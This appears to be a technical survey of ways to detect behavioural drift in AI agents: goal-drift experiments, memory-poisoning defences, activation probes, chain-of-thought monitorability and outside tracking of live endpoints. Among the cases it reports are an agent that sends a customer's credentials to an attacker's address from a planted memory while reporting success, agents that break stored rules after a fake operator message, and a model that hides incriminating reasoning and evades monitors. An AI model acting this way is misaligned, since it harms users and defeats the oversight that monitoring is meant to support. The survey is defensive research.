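If an agent puts 80% of its budget into low-emission shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift score is 0.2. All four models drifted to some extent. When the prompt stated a profit goal only briefly, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. Telling the agent to ignore emissions completely made it drift much less.

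In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, and all except GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini run that had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. All the takeovers used the same GPT-4o mini transcript, so the result shows that drift can pass from one agent to another, but not how often.

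This matters when a cheaper model does the early steps of a job or several agents share a conversation. A reference task that starts with an empty context would not reveal the weakness, so the shop could add some tasks that start halfway through a recorded session, including sessions in which an earlier agent made a mistake.

Menon and colleagues also changed the goal in the system prompt 15 steps into a session. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. If the shop corrects its refund rules at noon, every later trace will carry the new hash, but the agent may keep applying the old rules in sessions that were already open, so restarting those sessions would be safer than relying on the edit.

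Programming agents showed a more gradual change. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), an agent worked through 12 requests in random order while its system prompt told it to favour one value over another and comments in the code argued for the opposite. In one version, the prompt told the agent to save time by relying on an earlier login check, and the comments urged it to check again for security. GPT-5 mini never broke this instruction at the first step but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth, so a check of the first few steps would have passed every run.

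A simple text search of the code found these violations, and Saebo and colleagues considered it more reliable than a judge model. The agents mostly drifted towards security and privacy, which some deployers might welcome, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy under pressure.

Both experiments are easy to score because the agent has two possible actions and only one is correct. Real tasks are harder to score because they often require an agent to change its plan. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers have no agreed criterion for distinguishing goal drift from acceptable adaptation, and that the measures proposed so far are early and not standardised. If the shop's assistant stops offering replacement kettles after reading a recall notice, a drift score alone cannot show whether the change was right.

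### Nautilus Compass: a score computed on the user's prompt

Nautilus Compass is a monitor for programming agents whose weights the user cannot access. Chunxiao Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, describes how it compares each prompt with short texts called anchors. Positive anchors describe good working habits, and negative ones describe mistakes that users have complained about, such as assuming that a program works because the server reports it as active. An embedding model turns every text into a list of numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. The score is

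score = (average similarity to the three closest positive anchors) − (average similarity to the three closest negative anchors).

If the averages are 0.47 and 0.51, the score is −0.04. A score below −0.032 triggers a warning, which the harness adds to the model's context. A similarity of at least 0.538 to any single negative anchor also triggers one.

The AUC was 0.83 on prompts from real Claude Code sessions, labelled by a separate language model. The wording of the anchors had the largest effect. With general maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", the AUC on 100 invented prompts was 0.51, no better than chance. Rewriting the anchors as first-person sentences about concrete actions raised it to 0.79, and further changes raised it to 0.92. A more elaborate comparison model took 36 times as long and added less than 0.001. Because every revision was tested on the same 100 prompts, the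 0.92 is probably too high, and the 0.83 from real sessions is a better guide.

But Nautilus Compass computes the score from the user's prompt alone, before the agent has done anything, so the score does not measure the agent's behaviour. Two agents that receive the same prompt get the same score, even if one follows every rule and the other deletes the database. If the provider replaced the model, the scores would stay the same until users began to write differently. In terms of the attribution problem, the score can reveal a change in the mix of requests, p, but not in the agent's responses, B.

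Nautilus Compass detects requests that resemble past trouble. This has some value as a warning to the agent, but in a trial with six models the warnings clearly improved only one of four behaviours, resistance to making things up. The prompt may also contain indirect evidence about behaviour, for example when a user writes "I already told you not to edit that file". But to monitor behaviour, the harness would have to compare the agent's own messages and tool calls with the anchors, and the AUC of 0.83 does not measure how well that would work.

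### DriftGuard: which memory would change the action?

A misleading memory can be hard to spot from its wording. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address, and the agent sends the customer's credentials there while reporting a successful booking. A filter that searches for odd wording would miss this memory and instead remove another of the five, which looks suspicious but is harmless.

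Counterfactual replay finds the cause directly. Software restores the state just before an action, rewrites one memory to remove the suspect instruction, and reruns the rest of the task with everything else unchanged. If the agent now pays the airline, that memory was the cause.

This is far too slow for live use, because each memory requires its own replay. Suppose an agent takes eight actions and retrieves five memories before each. Checking the first action means five replays of eight steps, the second five replays of seven, and so on:

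5 × (8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 180 extra steps

to check a run of eight. The replays also need a copy of every tool in its earlier state, since nobody wants to pay for the same flight 40 times.

Pan and colleagues therefore do the replays in advance and train a smaller model on the results. For each memory, they record whether neutralising it changed the next action, stopped an attack, stopped a rule violation or allowed the task to succeed. They repeat each replay and take a majority vote, because agents vary from run to run. The smaller model learns to predict these four outcomes from what is known before the action. In live use, it scores each retrieved memory in a single pass. If any of the four scores reaches a threshold, DriftGuard neutralises the memory before the agent acts.

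The prediction's reliability depends on the replays used to make it. Pan and colleagues evaluated DriftGuard on benchmarks of deliberate attacks, whereas the shop's note about a late kettle refund was a genuine record that the assistant later applied too broadly. Changing one memory at a time can also miss duplicates. If two notes suggest that late refunds are fine, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear harmless. If the provider replaces the main model, different memories may start to influence it, so the deployer would probably need new replays.

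### The AppWorld study: recovery after somebody else's alarm

After an alarm, someone has to find where the run went wrong and what it changed. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* describes a small model that does this on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated applications such as email and music services. The model starts at the step where drift may have begun and works backwards, checking whether each action fits the task. If an action doesn't fit, the model lists what the agent wrote or sent, looks up the application's documentation, and classifies each change as reversible or irreversible. It stops once it finds several correct steps in a row. The harness then returns to the step before the drift if the agent has only read data, but refers the case to a person if the agent has changed anything.

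An external detector supplies the suspected starting step, so the study shows that a small model can use this information to choose a recovery, but not that any detector can supply it in time. The procedure only moves backwards from the suspected step and never inspects a payment made after it, so a detector that points too early could cause it to miss the most important action. The procedure must also end in either a rollback or a report to a person, with no option to dismiss a false alarm.

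The study also assumes that every step after the onset is wrong, although its definition of drift allows an agent to return to the task for a while. If an agent drifts, takes several correct steps and drifts again, the backward search could stop too soon.

### What the Agent Drift simulation can support

Rath looked at much longer histories, of up to 1,847 interactions, and proposed the Agent Stability Index. It combines 12 measures, each scaled from 0 (completely changed) to 1 (perfectly stable):

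index = 0.30 × consistency of responses + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination between agents + 0.20 × behavioural limits

Each of the four terms is the average of three measures. Software computes the index over the latest 50 interactions and raises an alarm if it falls below 0.75 in three successive windows.

The index could easily miss a serious fault. Rath calls the share of cases in which a person has to overrule the agent the ultimate indicator of drift. Yet it is one of three measures in the last group, which split a weight of 0.20 equally, so its own weight is only about 0.067. If people had to overrule every decision while everything else stayed stable, the index would fall only from 1 to 0.93. Even if all three measures in the group fell to zero, the index would be 0.80, still above the alarm threshold. A separate alarm on each important measure would avoid this problem.

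Rath reports that drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions across 847 simulated workflows. Rath counts drift from the moment the index falls below 0.85, though an alarm is triggered only below 0.75. The index is calculated over a window of 50 interactions, and the first 20 interactions serve as the baseline, so the window doesn't clear the baseline until interaction 70. The median of 73 may therefore reflect the length of the window as much as the agents' behaviour.

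A simulation can show whether an alarm rule works on a kind of drift that the researcher has specified. The shop could use one to find out how long a fall of one point a week would go unnoticed. But a simulation cannot show how often or how soon real agents drift, because those results follow from its assumptions. Rath's finding that three countermeasures together reduced drift by 81.5% also follows from the assumptions of a simulation. Its small p-values are not evidence about real agents, since running more simulated workflows would make them even smaller.

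### Features that make these changes visible

Constraints should be stored outside the text that the harness shortens. Chen's harness restored the rules word for word after every compaction, which reduced violations to zero in all seven models and took about 47 tokens. In a separate test with three models, agents still completed 99% of permitted requests. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any restrictions into a separate list, which captured 90–95% of them. On two-choice test questions, compliance rose from about 54%, close to guessing, to 93–96%.

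The harness can then check every new summary against the stored list. In Chen's data, agents broke the rule in 1% of runs where a simple keyword search found it in the summary, and in 43% of runs where the search did not. An alarm based on such a check goes off at compaction, before the agent acts again, so the shop does not have to wait for forbidden refunds to accumulate. The loss rate is worth recording even if the harness always restores the rules, because a sudden rise would show that the summaries have changed.

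Stored rules remain vulnerable if text in the conversation can cancel them. When Chen added a fake message from the operator that withdrew the rules, agents broke them in 17% of runs. Labelling the rules as impossible to override lowered the rate only to 10%. Permission to lift a rule should therefore reach the harness by a route separate from the conversation, such as a button in the manager's account.

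Each memory should record who or what wrote it, when, in which run, and under which version of the agent. In the shop, the note about the kettle would then show that a manager had approved one refund for one customer. As the airline example shows, this provenance cannot prove that a memory caused an action, but an investigator who has found a bad note can use it to find others from the same source. None of these experiments measured how much time that saves.

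Finally, ordinary code should check each irreversible action before it happens. Chen's software found forbidden emails and purchases by reading the arguments of the tool call, and a tool gateway could run the same test before letting the call through. Blocking a payment protects the customer and gives the monitor an immediate, dated sign that the agent has changed or lost a rule. Code cannot easily check an instruction such as "don't promise a delivery date unless the warehouse has confirmed it", so the gateway would need a judge model to read the message first.

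## Laboratory tests: reading the model's activations and written reasoning

While a language model produces a reply, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. Whoever runs the model can record them. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads either signal might catch a forbidden refund before the assistant requests the payment.

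### Finding a direction and projecting onto it

The activations for one token at one layer form a list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many traits of a model's output correspond roughly to a direction in that space. The further the activations lie in that direction, the stronger the trait tends to be. To find the direction, researchers collect responses with and without the trait, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

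v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

Suppose the shop runs an open model on its own servers and worries about sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. It asks the model the same questions twice, first instructing it to please the customer above all else and then to be candid. In this simplified example, each response has only three activations. The sycophantic responses average (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) and the candid ones average (0.8, 1.0, −1.1), so the difference is v = (1.2, 0, 1.6). Its length is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2, and dividing v by its length gives the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8).

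To project a new response onto this direction, the monitor multiplies each activation by the matching number and adds up the results. The candid average projects to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−1.1) = −0.40, and the sycophantic average to 1.60. In one long conversation, the monitor might record these values:

| Turn | Activations, averaged over the response | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.7, 3.0, −0.9) | −0.30 |
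| 5 | (1.0, 0.4, −0.1) | 0.52 |
| 10 | (1.6, 2.1, 0.3) | 1.20 |

By the tenth turn, the projection has moved 80% of the way from the candid average to the sycophantic one. The second activation varies most but has no effect on the projection, because it was the same in both groups.

Giving every run a graded score can reveal a change much sooner than counting a rare yes-or-no event. If the scores follow a bell curve and their average shifts by δ standard deviations, the evidence per run is D = δ²/2. For a shift of half a standard deviation, D is 0.125 and the delay formula gives about 74 runs, compared with 1,160 for a doubling of forbidden refunds. Faster detection only helps if a higher score means that the assistant treats customers differently.

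### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, automated the search for such directions. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), their method needs only a plain-language description of a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues note in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) that these directions can also detect changes in behaviour caused by further training. A company that runs its own model could give the old and new versions the same questions and compare their projections onto the sycophancy direction. This could indicate whether the new version is more sycophantic before any customer uses it.

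Lu and colleagues looked for a more general direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five instructions, and a judge model removed responses that were out of character. The direction, called the Assistant Axis, is the model's average activation in its ordinary role minus its average across the characters. A low projection onto this axis means that the model has moved away from its ordinary role.

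The researchers then tracked the projection turn by turn in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 on each of four subjects. The projection stayed in the normal range when the simulated user wanted help with programming or writing, but fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In one conversation, Llama's projection declined slowly as a distressed user became attached to the model, and near the end the model endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

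A low projection predicts harm only moderately well. In another experiment, the models answered a harmless question in character and then received a harmful request, such as one for advice on ransomware. The researchers combined 2,750 of these openings with 440 harmful requests. The first-turn projection had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers, so it accounted for about 15–27% of the variation. A model playing an angel is about as far from the ordinary assistant as one playing a demon, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Harmful answers very rarely followed a projection near the assistant end, so the projection is better at identifying safe conversations than dangerous ones.

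The projection also depends heavily on the user's latest message, which alone predicted 53–77% of the variation in the projection of the next response. In live traffic, a falling average might therefore mean only that more customers are upset. Fixed reference inputs remove this source of variation. If messages accounted for the same share of the variation in the shop's sycophancy scores, fixed inputs would reduce the 74 runs to between 17 and 35.

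Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the drift, using software that raised the projection back to a floor whenever it fell below it. In Qwen and Llama, harmful answers to prompts that use role-play to get around safety training fell by nearly 60%, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the settings using the same tests, so the true reduction may be smaller. The floor would not work as an alarm threshold because it lies close to the average for ordinary assistant responses, and perhaps half of them would trigger it.

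The users in these conversations were simulated. None of the three models was among the most capable, and none used written reasoning in the tests. The result for programming may not apply to long agent sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial persona drift in some models during such sessions, though it examined only the models' text.

### Task drift from activation differences

An earlier method compares activations within a single run. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, recorded a model's activations after it had read the user's task and again after it had read an outside document, then subtracted the first set from the second. A simple classifier used the difference to determine whether the document contained an instruction. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that tells the assistant to do something else. The researchers call the resulting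 departure from the user's task "task drift".

The tests covered six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. When the classifier used activations from the best layer, its AUC was at least 0.99 for every model, even though the test documents contained kinds of attack absent from the training data. With the first layer alone, the AUC was only 0.62–0.83. On a harder set of about 13,000 examples, including long and multilingual documents, the AUC for one model was 0.934, and retraining the classifier raised it to 0.989.

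The scores were about the same whether or not the model then followed the planted instruction. The method therefore detects that an instruction is in the wrong place, and an alarm doesn't mean the agent has misbehaved. If the shop's courier added "please confirm your address" to its tracking page, the assistant might trigger an alarm on every delivery question while still answering correctly.

The wording of the agent's own instructions also affects the score. When Mixtral 8x7B summarised ordinary chat logs, its average score was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for documents with a planted instruction. After the researchers added a firm order to ignore any instructions in the log, the average fell to 0.54. A deployer who edits such a sentence may need a new baseline, even if the model stays the same.

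### Probes in production

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, and some companies now use probes in live products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. These probes detect misuse by users rather than drift, but they show the error rates and costs of reading activations at this scale. The table compares the paper's selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that reads the same requests. The figures come from test sets, not live service.

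| Requests | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | False alarm | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, very long | False alarm | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

A false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean seven false alarms in the shop's 1,000 daily runs. But the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model monitor, because the model being monitored has already computed the activations. Using Flash only when the probe was unsure produced fewer errors than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

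Simple probes failed on long inputs, which are common in agent work. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because a few harmful sentences hardly change an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. A probe that used only the highest-scoring tokens missed no attacks but raised false alarms on 82% of harmless long prompts, because a longer text is more likely to contain a high score. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Projections averaged over a whole response could miss a brief lapse in the same way.

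### From a good score to a usable alarm

A probe with a high AUC can still make a poor alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes that predict whether a small agent (Qwen2.5-7B) will carry out instructions planted in its tool results. The agent attempted each task ten times. One probe had an AUC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But when its threshold was set to allow false alarms in at most 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out a planted instruction at least once. Another probe's threshold was meant to limit false alarms to 10% of tasks, but the actual rate was 19%.

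As with repeated significance tests, false alarms add up when a probe checks every step. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten steps and 64% over twenty, so a long run needs a much stricter threshold at each step.

To set that threshold with 95% confidence that at most 5% of harmless tasks will cause an alarm, the operator needs at least 59 independent harmless tasks, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05. In a test with a browser agent, Gao had only 23 and could not set a valid threshold, although the probe's AUC was 0.87.

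Recording the activations added no measurable delay when the model processed one request at a time, and a 0.067% delay when it processed eight together. These figures do not include running the probe or having people review its alarms.

Gao also points out that an unchanged model's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has read. In principle, someone with the full text and unlimited computing power could work out anything the activations reveal about the next action. Probes can still extract that information with little compute. When the weights change, the same text produces different activations, so projections on fixed inputs can show how an update has affected the model.

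### Reading the reasoning before an action

Suppose the shop's assistant writes in its reasoning that a refund request is five weeks late, but that it will pay because a stored note mentions a manager who approved another late refund. The reasoning shows both the forbidden action and the note that led to it, whereas an activation score alone would not identify the note. If the harness holds each payment until a monitor has read the reasoning, the monitor can stop this one and tell staff which note to correct.

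The monitor can also compare the reasoning with a baseline. Suppose the reasoning used to mention the 30-day limit in 95% of refund runs and now mentions it in only 70%. The evidence per run is D = 0.32, so the delay formula gives about 28 runs before an alarm. The assistant may still apply the limit without mentioning it, so the alarm should prompt someone to check the actual refunds.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues for monitoring models' written reasoning, which it calls a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations signed the position paper. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises the argument that today's models reason in ordinary language, so a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave. Emmons and colleagues found that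 on sufficiently hard tasks, a model needs the written steps to reach its answer, so the reasoning has to appear in the text.

Many agent decisions, such as whether to give a refund, are simple enough that a model can probably make them without writing out its reasons. Text that never mentions breaking a rule is therefore weak evidence that the model will follow it. Monitoring written reasoning could also become less reliable if companies change how they reward models during training, or build models that do more of their reasoning without producing text.

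### Measuring monitorability

Researchers distinguish the faithfulness of written reasoning, which is how accurately it describes the model's computation, from its monitorability, which is how well a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour. Reasoning that leaves out most of the computation can still show that the agent intends to break a rule. Monitorability is also easier to test, because researchers can check a monitor's verdict against what the agent did, while nobody has a complete account of the computation to compare with the reasoning.

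*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* has a language model grade the text on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These grades are easy enough to track across versions, but a text could score well on both and still omit why the assistant favoured one customer. Gao describes a more direct approach in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026) by Guan and colleagues, which covers the effects of changes to the input, the process a model follows and the properties of its output.

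Monitorability can fall from one model version to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and has more control over what it writes there. The system card, OpenAI's detailed account of its tests, found "significantly lower" monitorability at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

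The system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, separates ordinary tests from tests that encourage the model to evade monitoring. Astra sometimes avoided detection when encouraged to do so. OpenAI says that its concern about evasion comes largely from these tests, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

When monitorability falls, a drop in alarms is hard to interpret. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of forbidden refunds from the old model's reasoning but only 40% from the new model's. The number of alarms would halve even if the assistant made as many forbidden refunds as before. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If those flags relied partly on the written reasoning, lower monitorability could explain some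 of the difference. The shop can check whether forbidden refunds actually fell by counting them in its gateway log, which does not depend on what the model writes.

Future designs may leave less reasoning to read. OpenAI's Astra model reportedly uses a looped Transformer, which runs text through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation for each token it writes. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

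### Who has access, and what a new version changes

Reading activations requires the model's weights or access to the software that runs them. Providers have this access, as do deployers that run an open model themselves, but customers of a closed endpoint do not. Monitoring the chain of thought requires the full reasoning text, which some endpoints withhold or replace with a summary. A summary makes a poor baseline because a change in how the provider produces it could look like a change in the agent. Ordinary users usually can't see either the activations or the full reasoning text.

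A deployer with a closed endpoint could still run a small open model alongside it and read that model's activations. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not test whether their probes keep working after further training, so they suggest a similar arrangement, with a stable second model used only for detection. The second model's activations could reveal a suspicious instruction in a tracking page, but they could reveal that the provider had replaced the main model only through changes in the main model's text.

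After each update, anyone who reads the main model's activations needs to recheck or recalculate the directions and set new thresholds and baselines. In the earlier example, an update might add (0.5, 0, 0.5) to every response's activations without making the assistant any more sycophantic. Every projection would rise by 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.70, and a typical candid answer would score 0.30 instead of −0.40.

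*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested whether existing probes still work after open models are updated. They mostly kept working after quantization, but fine-tuning often made them unreliable. Probes for private information degraded most, while those for refusals were comparatively stable. Ordinary numerical noise is much less of a problem. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), which trained 768 probes, found that a probe on a fixed prompt still worked when the batch size and numerical precision differed from those used in training.

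A direction in a model's activations can survive much further training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions early in the training of OLMo-3-7B and found that they could still steer the finished model's behaviour. But this does not show that the old alarm threshold still applies. The chain of thought also needs a new baseline after an update, since the new model may simply write less.

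Duan found that realigning the activations, which takes little effort and no newly labelled examples, repaired every probe that needed it. In a drift monitor, this repair could hide a real increase in sycophancy if it makes the new version's average score match the old one's. To check for this, staff can score both versions' replies to the same reference inputs without knowing which version wrote them. If they find the new replies more sycophantic but the realigned projections are unchanged, the repair has removed the change that the monitor was supposed to detect.

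## Field measurements by outsiders on live services

Customers who cannot read a closed model's activations or full reasoning can still send it the same inputs repeatedly or review their own logs. In 2025 and 2026 several outsiders did so with commercial services, usually without knowing whether or when the provider had changed anything.

### Hourly tracking of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking on 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers. They sent queries every hour for more than four months in 2025 and collected over 1.7 million responses. Tracking started late or ended early for some endpoints, so it lasted about 83 days on average.

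The alarm rule was strict because no record of real changes was available to check alarms against. An alarm required S, the average shift in the tokens' logprobs from one 24-hour window to the next, to exceed 1.0 and be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. The fixed threshold filters out small shifts, and the relative one prevents constant alarms on endpoints that are always noisy.

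After a sudden change, S rises as new replies fill the later window. If the change is large enough to bring S to 2.0 eventually, S passes 1.0 after about 12 hours. But if the provider spreads the same change evenly over four days, each day differs only a little from the one before, so S never gets much above 0.5 and the rule would miss the change.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, one endpoint-year means one endpoint tracked for a year.

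| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

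Most of these counts are too small to rank the providers. At the overall rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint-year, Hyperbolic would have about a one-in-five chance of no changes. OpenAI would be expected to have about six changes, with roughly a 0.3% chance of none, so its endpoints were probably more stable than average. They may still have had updates too small to trigger the alarm rule.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. But if OpenAI, xAI and Azure served only closed models and the other seven providers only open ones, the open models had 34 changes in about 31 endpoint-years and the closed ones three in about 11, so the open models changed about four times as often. Although the published files don't change, a company that hosts somebody else's model can compress it to save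 money or replace the software that runs it, without changing the model's name.

Some of the changes were probably trivial. On one Chutes endpoint, the returned tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the software that converts text into tokens and back. On a Crusoe endpoint for DeepSeek R1, however, a different token became the most likely reply. Two changes on free endpoints for Mistral models also appeared on the paid endpoints for the same models, so those changes were unlikely to be chance fluctuations.

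In June and July 2025 the researchers asked some of the providers about the earlier alarms. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmed dates, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 alarms were false or how many changes the rule missed. If S were normally distributed, it would almost never rise 12 standard deviations above its mean by chance, but it may not be normally distributed on a busy server.

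### Daily tracking of 53 endpoints

In the second field study, Chauvin and colleagues used B3IT, which needs only the returned text. They searched 93 endpoints for border inputs (prompts with nearly tied first tokens) and chose 53 that had at least one. They then sent each endpoint its border inputs, up to five, three times a day for 23 days.

Eight endpoints showed a lasting change, with at least four stable days before and after it, which ruled out changes in the first or last few days of the study. Eight changes in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint-year, almost three times the rate in the logprob study. The two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the higher rate does not show that providers had begun to change models more often.

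The changelog of the hosting company Together AI confirms one of the eight changes. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Two more of the changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected that model to a newer version on 23 January, so these hosts may have made the same swap. The remaining five have no public explanation.

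### Which services outsiders can test

Logprob tracking works only on the 23% of OpenRouter's working endpoints that return logprobs. The ten providers in the table do not include Anthropic or Google, whose models many agents use.

B3IT can be used on more endpoints, since 78% of the 131 in a larger survey had at least one border input. Trying 2,000 prompts on each endpoint instead of 1,000 added only about three percentage points. However, the survey left out free endpoints and any with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens. That limit would exclude many leading commercial models, so the share for the models behind expensive agents is unknown.

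Hidden reasoning blocked the test on two endpoints, both on Amazon Bedrock. The researchers could have used the first visible word of the answer instead, but that word comes after reasoning that can differ from run to run, so it costs more to obtain and is harder to compare.

A minimum output length, such as OpenAI's 16 tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, is less of an obstacle. At GPT-4.1 prices, producing 16 tokens instead of one raises the annual cost of hourly queries from about $0.14 to about $1.70. The B3IT survey nevertheless dropped endpoints that returned more than one token for a one-letter prompt, so a minimum length can exclude a service from a study even when testing it would be affordable.

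### Daily benchmarks of models and coding agents

Endpoint tests do not show whether a model still does useful work. DailyBench tried to measure this with a version of the HELM Lite benchmark, but ended after 40 days because of its cost. At $5 a day for five models, it would have cost $365 per model per year, compared with an average of $0.52 per endpoint for hourly B3IT checks.

In 2026 similar projects began to track whole coding agents. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes one, unaffiliated with any model provider, that runs Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on 50 software tasks a day. The tasks were chosen because they are unlikely to appear in the model's training data. Running them would cost about $100–150 a day at API prices, so the operators use a $200-a-month subscription.

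Fifty tasks are too few to judge a single day. If the agent normally solves half of them, the daily pass rate varies by about 14 percentage points in either direction with no change at all. Over a week of 350 tasks, the range shrinks to about five points. The delay formula, with one false alarm per 10,000 tasks, gives these detection times:

| Fall in pass rate | Tasks needed | At 50 tasks a day |
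|---|---|---|
| 50% to 40% | about 460 | nine days |
| 50% to 47% | about 5,100 | over three months |

Repeating the same tasks every day reduces the noise somewhat, because the agent always solves some of them and always fails others. Small faults still can't be detected. One of the faults in Claude Code that April lasted only four days and lowered the score on one of Anthropic's own evaluations by 3%.

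Dylan Brown's tracker records daily pass rates for Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* charts them like share prices, with a line on each day's bar showing the 90% confidence interval, which helps readers avoid mistaking one bad day for a decline.

The tracker that Feedbagel describes always uses the newest release of Claude Code and the newest model, so it tests the harness and model that a customer with automatic updates would get. But each new model needs a new baseline, and a falling score does not show whether the model or the harness caused the drop. Benchmark tasks also miss faults that depend on how people use the product. Another of that spring's faults affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and a script that works straight through its tasks would never trigger it.

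### A user's analysis of her own logs

Heavy users can draw on logs of their own work, which trackers lack. In April 2026 a long complaint about Claude Code appeared on GitHub. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked the account that posted it to Stella Laurenzo, the director in the title. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

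According to VibeCodeHQ, Laurenzo and her collaborator Ben Vanik had been running more than 50 Claude Code sessions at once on compilers and graphics drivers. The analysis, which Claude itself wrote, covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April. Vanik, writing as benvanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, published these figures:

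| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

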